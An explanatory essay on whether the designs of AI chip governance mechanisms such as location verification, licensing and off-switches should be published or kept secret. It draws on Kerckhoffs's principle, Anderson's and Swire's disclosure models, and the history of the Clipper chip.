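# Open Design or Secrecy for AI Chip Governance Mechanisms

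## AI chip governance mechanisms and what it means to publish one

An AI chip governance mechanism is a function, built into an AI chip or attached to one, that reports, proves or restricts how or where people use the chip. AI chips are the processors, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but the officials who enforce the restriction cannot reliably tell where a chip goes after its first sale. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.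 A 2026 indictment alleges that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial-number stickers (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). A cryptographic key inside the silicon is much harder to move than a label, and most governance mechanisms rely on such a key.

Whoever designs such a mechanism must also decide who may see the design. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker will see everything except the keys, and they usually publish their designs. Designers of mechanisms for AI chips have reason to hesitate to publish, because the most capable attacker may be a government with the chips in its own laboratory.

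### Four kinds of mechanism

Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is, and it is the closest of the four mechanisms to routine use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and rates the software version of location verification as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

An operating licence is a signed digital permission that a chip needs to run properly. In a variant called offline licensing, each licence covers a set number of operations, and the chip slows down or stops once it has performed them. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 per cent of its performance.

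Off-switches build the same idea deeper into the chip's circuitry. The researcher James Petrie has proposed placing thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block would control a piece of logic that the chip needs and halt that logic when its allowance runs out. The chip would therefore stop unless new authorisation arrived, without anyone having to send a shutdown order. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would total 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU.

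Workload verification means checking what a chip has computed, such as how many operations it performed or which training data it used. In one method, the developer saves snapshots of a model at intervals during training, and a checker reruns selected stretches to see whether the results match. Another method uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot see into, and the hardware signs a report of what ran there. Ansari classifies both methods as still requiring research and development.

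A governance mechanism does not always require a new chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also includes software updates that use security features the hardware already has.

### The parts they rest on

Most of those features depend on pairs of keys. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The manufacturer keeps a private signing key at its own premises and uses it to approve firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip's controllers. Each chip also carries a unique private key, called a device key, that identifies it.

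The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds its keys and checks all other code before it runs. In a process called secure boot, the root of trust checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware when the chip powers up, and each piece then checks the next. If an owner rewrites the firmware to skip a licence check, the chip refuses to load it. The owner may still be able to avoid the check by installing an older version with a known hole, if the chip accepts it, because the old release still carries a valid signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 appears to have protection against such roll-backs but judges the protection probably too weak for governance.

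Attestation is a statement about a device's identity or software, signed with a key held in the hardware. It lets a distant party learn which firmware version a particular chip is running. The last part is the secure enclosure, a physical barrier that reveals tampering or responds to it, for example by erasing the keys.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Satellite positioning is unreliable for locating chips because the signals penetrate data centres poorly and a forger can imitate them with about $200 of equipment. Delay-based location verification relies on the speed of light instead. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its device key and returns it. The server checks the signature and stops the clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

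Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

D = 200 × t / 2 kilometres.

A signed reply within 10 ms thus allows 5 ms each way and puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also considers a stricter rule. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no owner can exceed. The same reply would then show only that the chip is within 1,500 km. The drawback is that many honest owners would fail the check, and based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought more than half of nearby chips might reply too slowly to pass.

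The result is the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. An owner who delays the reply only widens the circle in which the chip might be, and a regulator can refuse to clear any chip whose reply takes longer than a set time. But ordinary internet delays also widen the circle. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 ms, which the formula converts to a maximum distance of 35,600 km, though no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. The method therefore needs landmarks that are close to the chips and have good connections.

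It also needs a tight time limit. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes running the check over mobile networks, points out that the verifier must set the limit above the slowest reply from a correctly located chip, and that each extra millisecond lets a chip pass from about 100 km farther away by fibre. Suppose chips in the landmark's own city sometimes take 8 ms to reply. Then a chip nearly 800 km away can also pass if its owner leases a direct line free of detours and congestion. IAPS estimated that such a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. The owner can evade the check this way without stealing a secret or knowing the chip's design.

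Even so, the scheme is cheap enough to be attractive. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A rudimentary version has already run on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own.

A designer could publish the protocol, the arithmetic, the chip's public key and the firmware that handles the exchange, because none of them makes a distant chip respond sooner. The device's private key must stay secret, because an owner who extracted it could install it in any computer beside the landmark and send the chip elsewhere while the computer returned prompt, correctly signed replies. Because of this risk, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify GPUs by their physical quirks instead of by keys. They report up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale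 tests.

Keeping the map of landmarks secret would probably make it only slightly harder to fake a chip's location. To make the chip appear to be in a chosen false location, a cheater has to delay the replies to different landmarks by different amounts, which IAPS notes takes some knowledge of where the landmarks are. But the chip talks to the landmarks over the owner's own network, so the owner can record their addresses and time the replies.

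### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Military cryptographers had faced the same choice by the late nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for telegraph ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs' principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and the enemy must be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated this as "the enemy knows the system". The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the keys without notes and change them at will. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, derives a general rule from these two requirements: every secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

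Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea into computing in 1975, as the principle of "open design" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that "The design should not be secret," in a passage that Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*. Protection should come from keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. They argued that an open design lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without weakening it, and lets any sceptical user check that the system is adequate before relying on it.

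These principles are narrower than people sometimes think. Kerckhoffs's principle is an assumption to design under, so an unpublished cipher satisfies it if the cipher would stay secure after its design was stolen. Publishing a weak design does not fix it, and experts may never review it. All three formulations are consistent with secrecy slowing an attacker down, since the attacker must spend time recovering what the designer withheld. The objection is to security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers' ignorance of the design for some or all of a system's protection. Once one attacker has recovered the design and shared it, secrecy no longer delays attacks on any device that uses it.

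If the manufacturer fuses a device key into an AI chip's silicon, nobody can change the key later, so the chip fails Kerckhoffs's third requirement. Giving each chip a different key makes up for this, because an attacker who extracts one key can impersonate only one chip, and a regulator who finds out can remove that chip from a register. The damage is not limited in this way if the mechanism depends on a secret in the design, such as a debugging command nobody has noticed. Whoever notices the command has a class break, an attack that works on every device of the same design with little extra effort.

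### The layers of a design

"Publishing the design" can mean several different things, because a chip's design exists as a stack of separate documents and files.

| Layer | What it contains | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Protocols, message formats, rules for keys and licences | Whether the scheme would work if built as described |
| Firmware source | The code for the chip's controllers, in readable form | Whether the code follows the specification |
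| RTL (register-transfer level code) | The source description from which engineers make a digital chip | Whether the logic includes functions that the specification omits |
| Physical layout | The position of each transistor and wire | Whether the layout matches the RTL, and whether images of a real chip match the layout |
| Enclosure and sensor design | Barriers, tamper sensors, the conditions that erase the keys | How much work an intrusion would take |
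| Manufacturing records | Factories, test results, the procedure for loading keys | Whether a given chip came from the published design, and who could have copied its keys |

A company can release any of these and withhold the rest. The choice matters because the upper layers establish little about a particular chip. For example, if the firmware source is public and compiles to exactly the same file every time, a reader can compare that file with the version a chip attests to. But the chip's own root of trust produces the attestation, so the comparison convinces only someone who already trusts the hardware.

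Kerckhoffs's division between system and key also gets harder to apply further down the table. A protocol can be fully public because its security depends entirely on the key. But an enclosure protects by making intrusion slow and difficult, and a drawing of its sensor locations might save an intruder time.

Who gets to read a layer is a separate choice. Publishing it lets anyone read it. The designer can instead disclose it only to chosen reviewers, such as a testing laboratory bound by a confidentiality agreement or a foreign government's engineers in a supervised reading room, but everyone else then has to trust the reviewers' word. A firm can also post its RTL for inspection while forbidding anyone to manufacture from it, whereas an open-source licence allows others to build and modify the design. Permission to read is enough for finding many flaws, but a buyer who would rather have a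 trusted local company make the part than accept the seller's also needs permission to reuse the design.

### When the owner is the attacker

Consumer devices and data centres already use mechanisms of this general type. CNAS's examples include the iPhone, which refuses unauthorised applications, and Google's remote checks that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Google owns those chips and wants the check to succeed. The security module that some video games use to prevent cheating is a closer comparison to AI chip governance because it guards against the device's owner, though only a game is at stake.

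The owner of a chip with a governance mechanism may be the attacker the mechanism has to withstand, and may also be a state or have one behind it. The owner has the chip for years without supervision and can buy enough chips to destroy some in experiments. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) warned that companies do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The report describes three settings. In the minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly fear discovery. In the covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantially but still want to avoid getting caught. In the openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care who knows. A domestic cloud company belongs in the first setting, a shell company buying for someone else in the second, and an intelligence service in the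 third.

Governments have laboratories that can strip a chip's packaging, probe its wires and alter individual circuits. Ansari doubts that this defeats governance, because doing it to thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive, and worries more about a state corrupting the design or the factory so that every chip leaves with the same hidden flaw. The cost argument is sound for device keys, because extracting the second key takes about as much work as the first. It is much weaker if a few months of work on a dozen chips, destroyed in the process, reveals a firmware flaw or a secret shared by the whole product line, because the other chips can then be compromised with little further work.

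Ansari would accept tamper evidence, the standard international nuclear inspectors use, which requires only that an attack leave marks someone can find later. CNAS also thinks this could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Getting hold of the chips is the difficult part. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or similar office. Failure to comply would trigger an investigation, but an owner who does not mind being discovered could ignore the request.

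A foreign buyer, in turn, has to wonder whether a mechanism that reports location also reports something else, or whether the seller's government can switch the chip off at will. CNAS maintains that good mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, but a wary buyer, like Saltzer and Schroeder's sceptical user, will want to inspect the design before believing that. The same buyer may also be the attacker the designers fear most, and engineers who read the RTL to look for a back door can also look for a way round the licence check.

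## When publishing a design helps the defender and when it helps the attacker

Whether publishing a design makes a chip safer depends on how much it helps reviewers find flaws, how much it helps attackers, and what happens to a flaw after someone finds it. In an idealised case, the help to reviewers and the help to attackers cancel exactly. This case is a useful baseline because AI chips depart from it in several identifiable ways.

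### Anderson's symmetry result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson analyzed security using a theory that engineers use to predict how often software will fail after a given amount of testing. He treated security flaws as bugs and attackers as testers.

Suppose a random test triggers flaw *i* with probability Eᵢ, and engineers fix each flaw as soon as a test reveals it. After *t* tests, flaw *i* is still present with probability e^(−Eᵢt). The expected rate at which the next test hits a flaw is the sum over all the flaws, each weighted by how often it strikes:

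E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

The constant K reflects how good the code was to begin with. (The formula in the body of Anderson's paper leaves out the weight Eᵢ, but the appendix includes it.)

The failure rate E falls as 1/t because testers find the easy flaws early and the very obscure ones rarely cause failures. After *t* tests, most failures therefore come from flaws that take roughly *t* tests to find. If the flaws are spread evenly across orders of magnitude of difficulty, their combined failure rate works out at K/t, where K is a constant. Even without that assumption, the failure rate has a ceiling. The number of remaining flaws, N, falls at the rate E, and E falls over time, so N + Et can't rise above its starting value, N₀, and E can never exceed N₀/t. Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate, or the ceiling on it.

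Now suppose secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the testers had the design and the attackers do not, the attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(λt). But if the testers lacked the design too, their *t* tests were only as effective as t/λ tests with it, and they left more flaws behind. An attacker with the design would find those flaws at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. Attackers without it are λ times slower, which brings the rate back to K/t.

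| Who has the design | Rate at which an attacker's tests succeed |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | K/t |
| Neither | K/t |
| Testers only | K/λt |
| Attackers only | λK/t |

The first two rows show Anderson's result that a system open to everyone and a system closed to everyone are equally secure in the long run.

A chip company never quite fits either row, because its own engineers always have the design. Anderson argued that for commercial software, a few dozen insiders hardly matter beside tens of thousands of outside testers, even if λ is as large as 100. A chip's root of trust may attract far fewer outside testers. If insiders test for *a* hours and outsiders for *b*, extending Anderson's formula gives an attacker without the design a success rate of K/(λa + b) if the company keeps the design secret and K/(a + b) if it publishes. Publication therefore has to attract at least (λ −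 1)a extra hours of outside testing to break even. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of Anderson's argument, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ at 5 and 10,000 hours of inside testing, outsiders would have to test for an extra 40,000 hours.

If the attacker steals the design, however, the secret chip fails at a rate of K/(a + b/λ), which is higher than the published chip's rate as long as outsiders do any testing. So a company that keeps its design secret is assuming that few honest outsiders would have examined it and that no attacker will get a copy.

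### Who looks, who reports and who fixes

According to Anderson, the symmetry requires enough flaws for statistics to work, independent flaws, random discovery and immediate repair. He never claimed that real systems meet these conditions. A small root of trust may not meet the first, since it might contain two serious flaws or none.

Testers rarely find flaws at random. Hostile testers find more than evaluators paid by the vendor, and people can become hostile suddenly. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany lost legal access to the programme and worked hard to break the encryption. Volunteers tend to fix what annoys them, and Anderson doubted that they would give Linux's smartcard drivers the concentrated attention that an enemy government might. Volunteers could also neglect the code that checks an AI chip's licence, because few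 people outside the industry would read it for pleasure, whereas governments subject to export controls have a strong reason to study it.

Obscurity can also hide how little scrutiny a design has received. Banks protected cash-machine PINs with cryptographic processors whose designs were relatively obscure, and for some 20 years few people outside the payments industry gave them much attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective within a few years.

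A state that finds a way to unlock AI chips will use it without reporting it, so its testing never improves the product. Honest researchers do report flaws, but vendors may be slow to act. Anderson recalled giving one vendor nine months' notice before publication, all of which the company spent arguing over which department was to blame. A study he cites found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them.

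When a system has many flaws, a defender can test it far longer than an attacker and still probably miss the flaw the attacker finds. If there are a million flaws and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average, an attacker who needs only one can expect to find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that the attacker's is among them is about one in a thousand. In Anderson's summary, Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) argued that if flaws really are independent, announcing and fixing them may do net harm, because patched machines become hardly any safer while unpatched ones become trivial to attack. Other economists disagreed and wanted faster disclosure or more liability for vendors.

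There is some evidence that disclosure endangers unpatched machines. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws fully disclosed to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed more narrowly. Full disclosure sped up the spread of attacks, took them to more targets and raised the risk of a first attack. But this evidence is about announcing known flaws. Publishing a design can happen years earlier, before anyone has found a flaw in it and while engineers can still change the circuit.

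### Swire's variables, applied to AI chips

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, considered what attackers can learn about a defense in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), a draft of the model he published in 2004. He starts with the example of a pit covered with leaves, which catches the first intruder but fails against the second if the first survived and told him where it was. Secrecy therefore helps the defender most when attacks are few, when attackers learn little from each one, and when they cannot pass on what they learn.

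According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire's 2004 article classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. Open source advocates assume that disclosure helps attackers little and defenders a lot, while military planners assume the reverse. Swire uses the term "information sharing" for cases where disclosure helps both sides a great deal, and "public domain" for cases where it helps neither. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls the model semi-mathematical, since it ranks its factors high or low without attaching numbers. The model can still be used to sort the parts of an AI chip by how much disclosure would help each side.

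**Number of attacks.** Swire claimed that hidden traps deter a hacker with a single copy of a program. When he took his paper to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, one of them objected that anyone can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replied that the program may be on someone else's machine, where the attacker has only occasional access. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes the exchange. An AI chip governance mechanism involves both situations. The owner can probe the chip's firmware in private, but the regulator's server is elsewhere and can log every failed attempt.

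Physical attacks are different because they use up chips. If opening the enclosure erases the keys, the attacker loses a chip with each mistake. Swire noted that a hacker with many copies of a program does not mind if a few freeze up. Similarly, a government with a warehouse of GPUs can lose a few while experimenting, but a smuggler with eight can make only a few failed attempts.

**Learning.** A tamper sensor resembles Swire's pit, since an attacker whose intrusion kills the chip learns roughly where the sensor was. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass repeatedly without noticing. In chip governance, the nearest equivalents to the camera are the regulator's tools, such as the rule for choosing which owners to inspect. Ansari describes software that detects AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent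 accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Publishing its exact thresholds would help operators disguise training, and keeping them secret works as long as operators cannot tell what triggered an investigation.

**Communication.** News of a software attack can spread worldwide in a day, but Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that it often spreads more slowly. Many attackers follow a script and are stuck if one step fails. An unlocking method that needs a specialist laboratory might stay within one government for some time, whereas modified firmware could reach every smuggler who can pay for it. Swire advised defenders facing a determined state to assume that it knows any flaw they know.

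**Ability to patch.** Announcing a flaw that has no fix teaches attackers how to use it without helping the defender. Firmware flaws can usually be fixed, but the owner of a governed chip may prefer not to install the fix. A regulator can encourage owners to install it by issuing new licences only to chips that attest to running the corrected version. This works if the flaw doesn't also let the owner forge the attestation, and if the chip can't be returned to older firmware.

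Circuits cannot be patched, and neither can mask ROM, which is memory with contents fixed at the factory. Ansari notes that Petrie's off-switch design uses mask ROM to store the public keys that check licences. Publishing those keys does no harm, but if a matching private key leaks, every chip that holds the public key will accept forged licences for as long as it is in use, unless the designers built in a way to retire the key. Replacing the hardware is slow. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

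The date of publication matters as much as the decision to publish. A reviewer who finds a flaw in the RTL before manufacture can save the whole product line, but the same finding after shipment may help only the attacker. The FlexHEG proposal, which describes a processor that would monitor an AI chip, likewise states that hardware favours the attacker.

### How a certificate rewards secrecy

In chip security, evaluators already score secrecy as part of a product's strength under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products that smartcard makers rely on heavily. To judge whether a card is strong enough, an independent laboratory rates the difficulty of each attack it can devise. It adds points for the time, expertise, equipment, number of sample chips and "knowledge of the target" that the attack requires. Evaluators score devising the attack separately from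 repeating it.

An attack earns no points for knowledge of the target if it needs only public information, and the most points if it needs design details that only a few people inside the company may see. Suppose an attack scores *P* points on the other factors and confidentiality adds *s*. If the pass mark *T* is above *P* but no higher than *P* + *s*, the card passes while its design is confidential but would fail if the company published the design, even though the silicon is the same.

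Rating a chip as harder to attack because its design is confidential can be defended, since recovering the design takes real work and a rating that ignored that work would be wrong on the day of the test. But the score then depends on a secret that the chip itself cannot protect and that a contractor can leak. Rewarding confidentiality also gives companies a reason to withhold designs from outside researchers, who have broken certified chips before and might find flaws the evaluators missed.

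Anderson's doubts about evaluators paid by the vendor apply here too. He also pointed out that one firm designs the chip in a typical card, another makes it, and others add the operating system and the cryptographic code. Obscure designs make it easier for each firm to blame another for a failure.

A score of this kind also rates the difficulty of an attack but does not account for whether the attacker wants to unlock eight chips or 100,000.

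### What secrecy costs an attacker per chip

If secrecy forces an attacker to spend R dollars once on reverse engineering, and the attacker then unlocks *n* chips, secrecy adds R/*n* dollars to the cost of each. The added cost per chip therefore falls as the attacker unlocks more. The illustrative figures below compare a state that unlocks 100,000 chips, a smuggling ring that unlocks 2,400 (the size of the order in the CNAS example) and a smuggler who unlocks eight. They do not estimate the cost of any real attack.

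| Assumption | State, 100,000 chips | Ring, 2,400 chips | Smuggler, 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering costs $50 million | $500 | $20,833 | $6.25 million |
| Better tools cut that to $5 million | $50 | $2,083 | $625,000 |
| The chips span four designs, at $50 million each | $2,000 | $83,333 | $25 million |
| The design has an even chance of leaking first | $250 | $10,417 | $3.125 million |
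| The design has leaked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An extra $500 would hardly deter a state from unlocking a processor that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The smuggler will certainly not spend $6.25 million a chip, but he may be able to buy a finished tool from the state or someone else. He would then pay the price of the tool, and the design's secrecy would no longer affect him. The large numbers in the right-hand column therefore apply only if each attacker works alone.

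Changing the design helps the defender more than the table might suggest. Swire proposed shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy would fail on the next. Separate circuit designs would be expensive, but a unique key in each chip has a similar effect at little cost. If extracting a key takes $20,000 of laboratory work per chip, the state has to spend $2 billion on its 100,000 chips, and $50 million of reverse engineering adds only 2.5 per cent to that. A leaked drawing would save the state the $50 million but not the $2 billion, unless it also showed a cheaper attack.

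These calculations leave out time. A secret that takes two years to recover may protect a chip for much of its useful life, even if the attacker can easily afford the work. A regulator who only wants to delay a rival therefore has more reason to keep a design secret than one who needs the mechanism to hold for the length of a treaty.

### When AI does the searching

Both R and λ depend on how hard it is to find flaws, and AI models now do some of that work. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an essay by a security practitioner, discusses researcher Dino Dai Zovi's argument that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws, every unnecessary piece of exposed code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. Dai Zovi assumes this multiplier and does not measure it. He proposes reducing both the code that attackers can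 reach and the code that the system has to trust.

The case for disclosure depends less on how much AI speeds up the work than on whether it speeds up work on source code and compiled code equally. An owner can often obtain a chip's firmware in compiled form, as the machine instructions that the chip runs, without the readable source. If AI speeds up work on both forms equally, λ does not change. If it helps more with compiled code, λ falls, and withholding the source protects a company less. In the earlier example, a fall in λ from 5 to 2 would cut the extra outside testing that publication has to attract from 40,000 hours to 10,000. If AI helps more with readable source, λ rises and secrecy becomes more valuable, as long as nobody steals the code.

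The first possibility seems likelier for firmware, because turning machine instructions back into readable code is laborious for people but well suited to automation. That would favour publication, provided the company runs the same tools over the code first and can ship fixes quickly. It would also make compiled firmware more useful to honest reviewers. Unmitigated Risk cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which Apple runs AI requests from its devices. Apple records every production build in a public log that nobody can alter undetected, and a device will communicate only with a server whose attested software matches an entry. Apple also gives outsiders a virtual environment for examining the software.

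AI does less to help attackers reverse-engineer circuits than firmware. An attacker without the RTL still has to open the chip, photograph its layers and trace the wiring, and software can speed up only the tracing. If the RTL is published, a model can start analyzing it the same day. The case for withholding circuit designs may therefore weaken more slowly than the case for withholding firmware. A company that plans to publish its circuit designs also has a stronger reason to do so before manufacture, when it can still fix the flaws that models find.

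## Government cryptography: the Clipper chip, the AES competition and Dual_EC_DRBG

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, a commercial chip with a built-in governance mechanism. It encrypted telephone calls and data but guaranteed the government a way to read them. Its designers put both functions in tamper-resistant hardware and kept the cipher classified. Nvidia cited Clipper in 2025 when it argued against building kill switches into GPUs. The government chose its next cipher, AES, through an open competition. A few years later it published a standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, that may have contained a trapdoor.

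### How key escrow worked

As Matt Blaze recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), AT&T announced a telephone device in 1992 that encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the public US cipher of the time. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed Clipper as an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch, and in return the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each. The government also offered to let manufacturers freely export products that used Clipper, while other strong encryption needed an arms licence.

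Key escrow means leaving a copy of an encryption key with a third party. In Clipper it took five steps:

1. At manufacture, each chip received a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two federal agencies each kept one half of the unit key, and neither could reconstruct it alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key.
3. The sending chip encrypted the session key with its unit key, added its serial number and a checksum, and encrypted the whole package with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. Its 128 bits consisted of 32 for the serial number, 80 for the encrypted session key and 16 for the checksum.
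4. The receiving chip checked the access field and would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one.
5. An investigator who had recorded the call used the family key to read the serial number, then took a legal authorisation to the two agencies. Their halves gave the unit key, which unlocked the session key, which unlocked the call.

The fourth step enforced the policy. Without it, a user could simply leave the access field out.

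### What five reviewers could check in five weeks

Because the cipher, Skipjack, was secret, the government needed someone to vouch for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that issues US encryption standards, invited 11 outside experts to examine it, and five accepted. The *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning et al., 1993) describes a three-day meeting in June at which Skipjack's designer explained the reason for each feature. The reviewers met again in July and issued the report about five weeks after they started.

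The reviewers ran tests on an NSA supercomputer to see whether Skipjack's output looked random. They also looked for weak keys and for vulnerability to differential cryptanalysis, a method that tracks how a small change in the message alters the output. They found no attack faster than trying every key, and they calculated how long Skipjack would resist that. Its keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, so there were 2²⁴ times as many. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993.

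The reviewers acknowledged that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Their confidence therefore rested partly on what NSA staff told them. They also put off judging the escrow system, parts of which the government was still designing.

The reviewers concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping it secret. The government classified the cipher instead to stop people from building devices that worked with Clipper chips but sent no usable access field, and to keep foreign analysts from learning NSA design techniques. Clipper's protection against eavesdroppers therefore satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, but its protection of the government's access relied partly on the cipher's secrecy.

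### A checksum that was too short

Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when Clipper appeared. The NSA gave him prototype plug-in cards containing a later chip with the same escrow functions and agreed to let him publish whatever he found. He wanted to know how the chip made sure users sent a genuine access field.

His experiments, described in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994), used only the card's normal interface, without attacking the cipher or opening the hardware. The card rejected an access field if he changed a single bit of it or reused it from an earlier session. But a receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the field contained the right session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values.

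A random string would therefore pass about once in 65,536 attempts, and the sender's own card could test candidates before anything went out. Each test took 38 milliseconds, so the average search lasted

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

With 60 cards in parallel, the search would take less than 45 seconds. The receiving chip would then decrypt the message as usual, but an investigator who opened the access field would find random bits. Blaze built a working version for encrypted file storage. He thought the delay might be acceptable for email and fax but made the method impractical for telephone calls. Two users who both wanted to avoid escrow did not need the search, because they could arrange never to send the field.

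NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994, quotes a figure of 28 minutes from an earlier draft. NIST replied that the designers had known that a user willing to take enough trouble could nullify the access feature, and that anyone who wanted to do so would probably choose something simpler, such as encrypting the message with a second product first. This is a good answer to Blaze, but it weakens the case for classifying Skipjack. If evaders already had easier options, hiding the cipher did little to stop them. NIST also judged the attack by the effort required of one user. Blaze pointed out that once someone had written the modified software, others could install it with little or no skill, which makes the attack a class break.

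A long enough checksum would have made the search impractical. At the same speed, a 32-bit checksum would have taken one card about five years on average and 60 cards about a month, while a 64-bit checksum would have taken billions of years. But the 128-bit field was full, and enlarging it would have required changes to chips and protocols. Blaze considered slowing each check to two seconds, but this would have made the search only about 50 times longer and annoyed honest users. Chips could also have destroyed themselves after too many invalid fields, but then a vandal could have disabled them by injecting noise into the line. An AI chip that locks itself after several failed licence checks would have a similar problem.

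In *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Smid (2021) asks whether a larger community of designers would have avoided the flaw. Miles Smid led NIST's work on that standard, so he is unlikely to be biased against government cryptography. There is some reason to think a larger community would have avoided it. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with first pointing out the possible weakness, in an internet newsgroup in January 1994. Shirriff only needed to know the length of the checksum and have a reason to wonder whether it was enough, without any advanced mathematics or knowledge of Skipjack.

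Better review might not have saved Clipper. Blaze later thought it would have failed even with a sound access field. The database of escrowed keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on it.

### Skipjack in public

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. According to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998), the aim was to let companies build compatible software and smartcards. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, gave a different explanation. The military's new messaging system worked only with Skipjack and a companion algorithm. The NSA could not install the necessary hardware fast enough, so it had to put the algorithms into software, where keeping them secret made little sense. If Schneier was right, the secrecy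 ended because it had become too inconvenient, not because someone had stolen the design.

Academic cryptographers started work at once. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues wrote a first note the day after Skipjack was published, following several hours of analysis, as they mention in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (1998). Their best-known result followed at a conference in 1999, and the full version is in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005).

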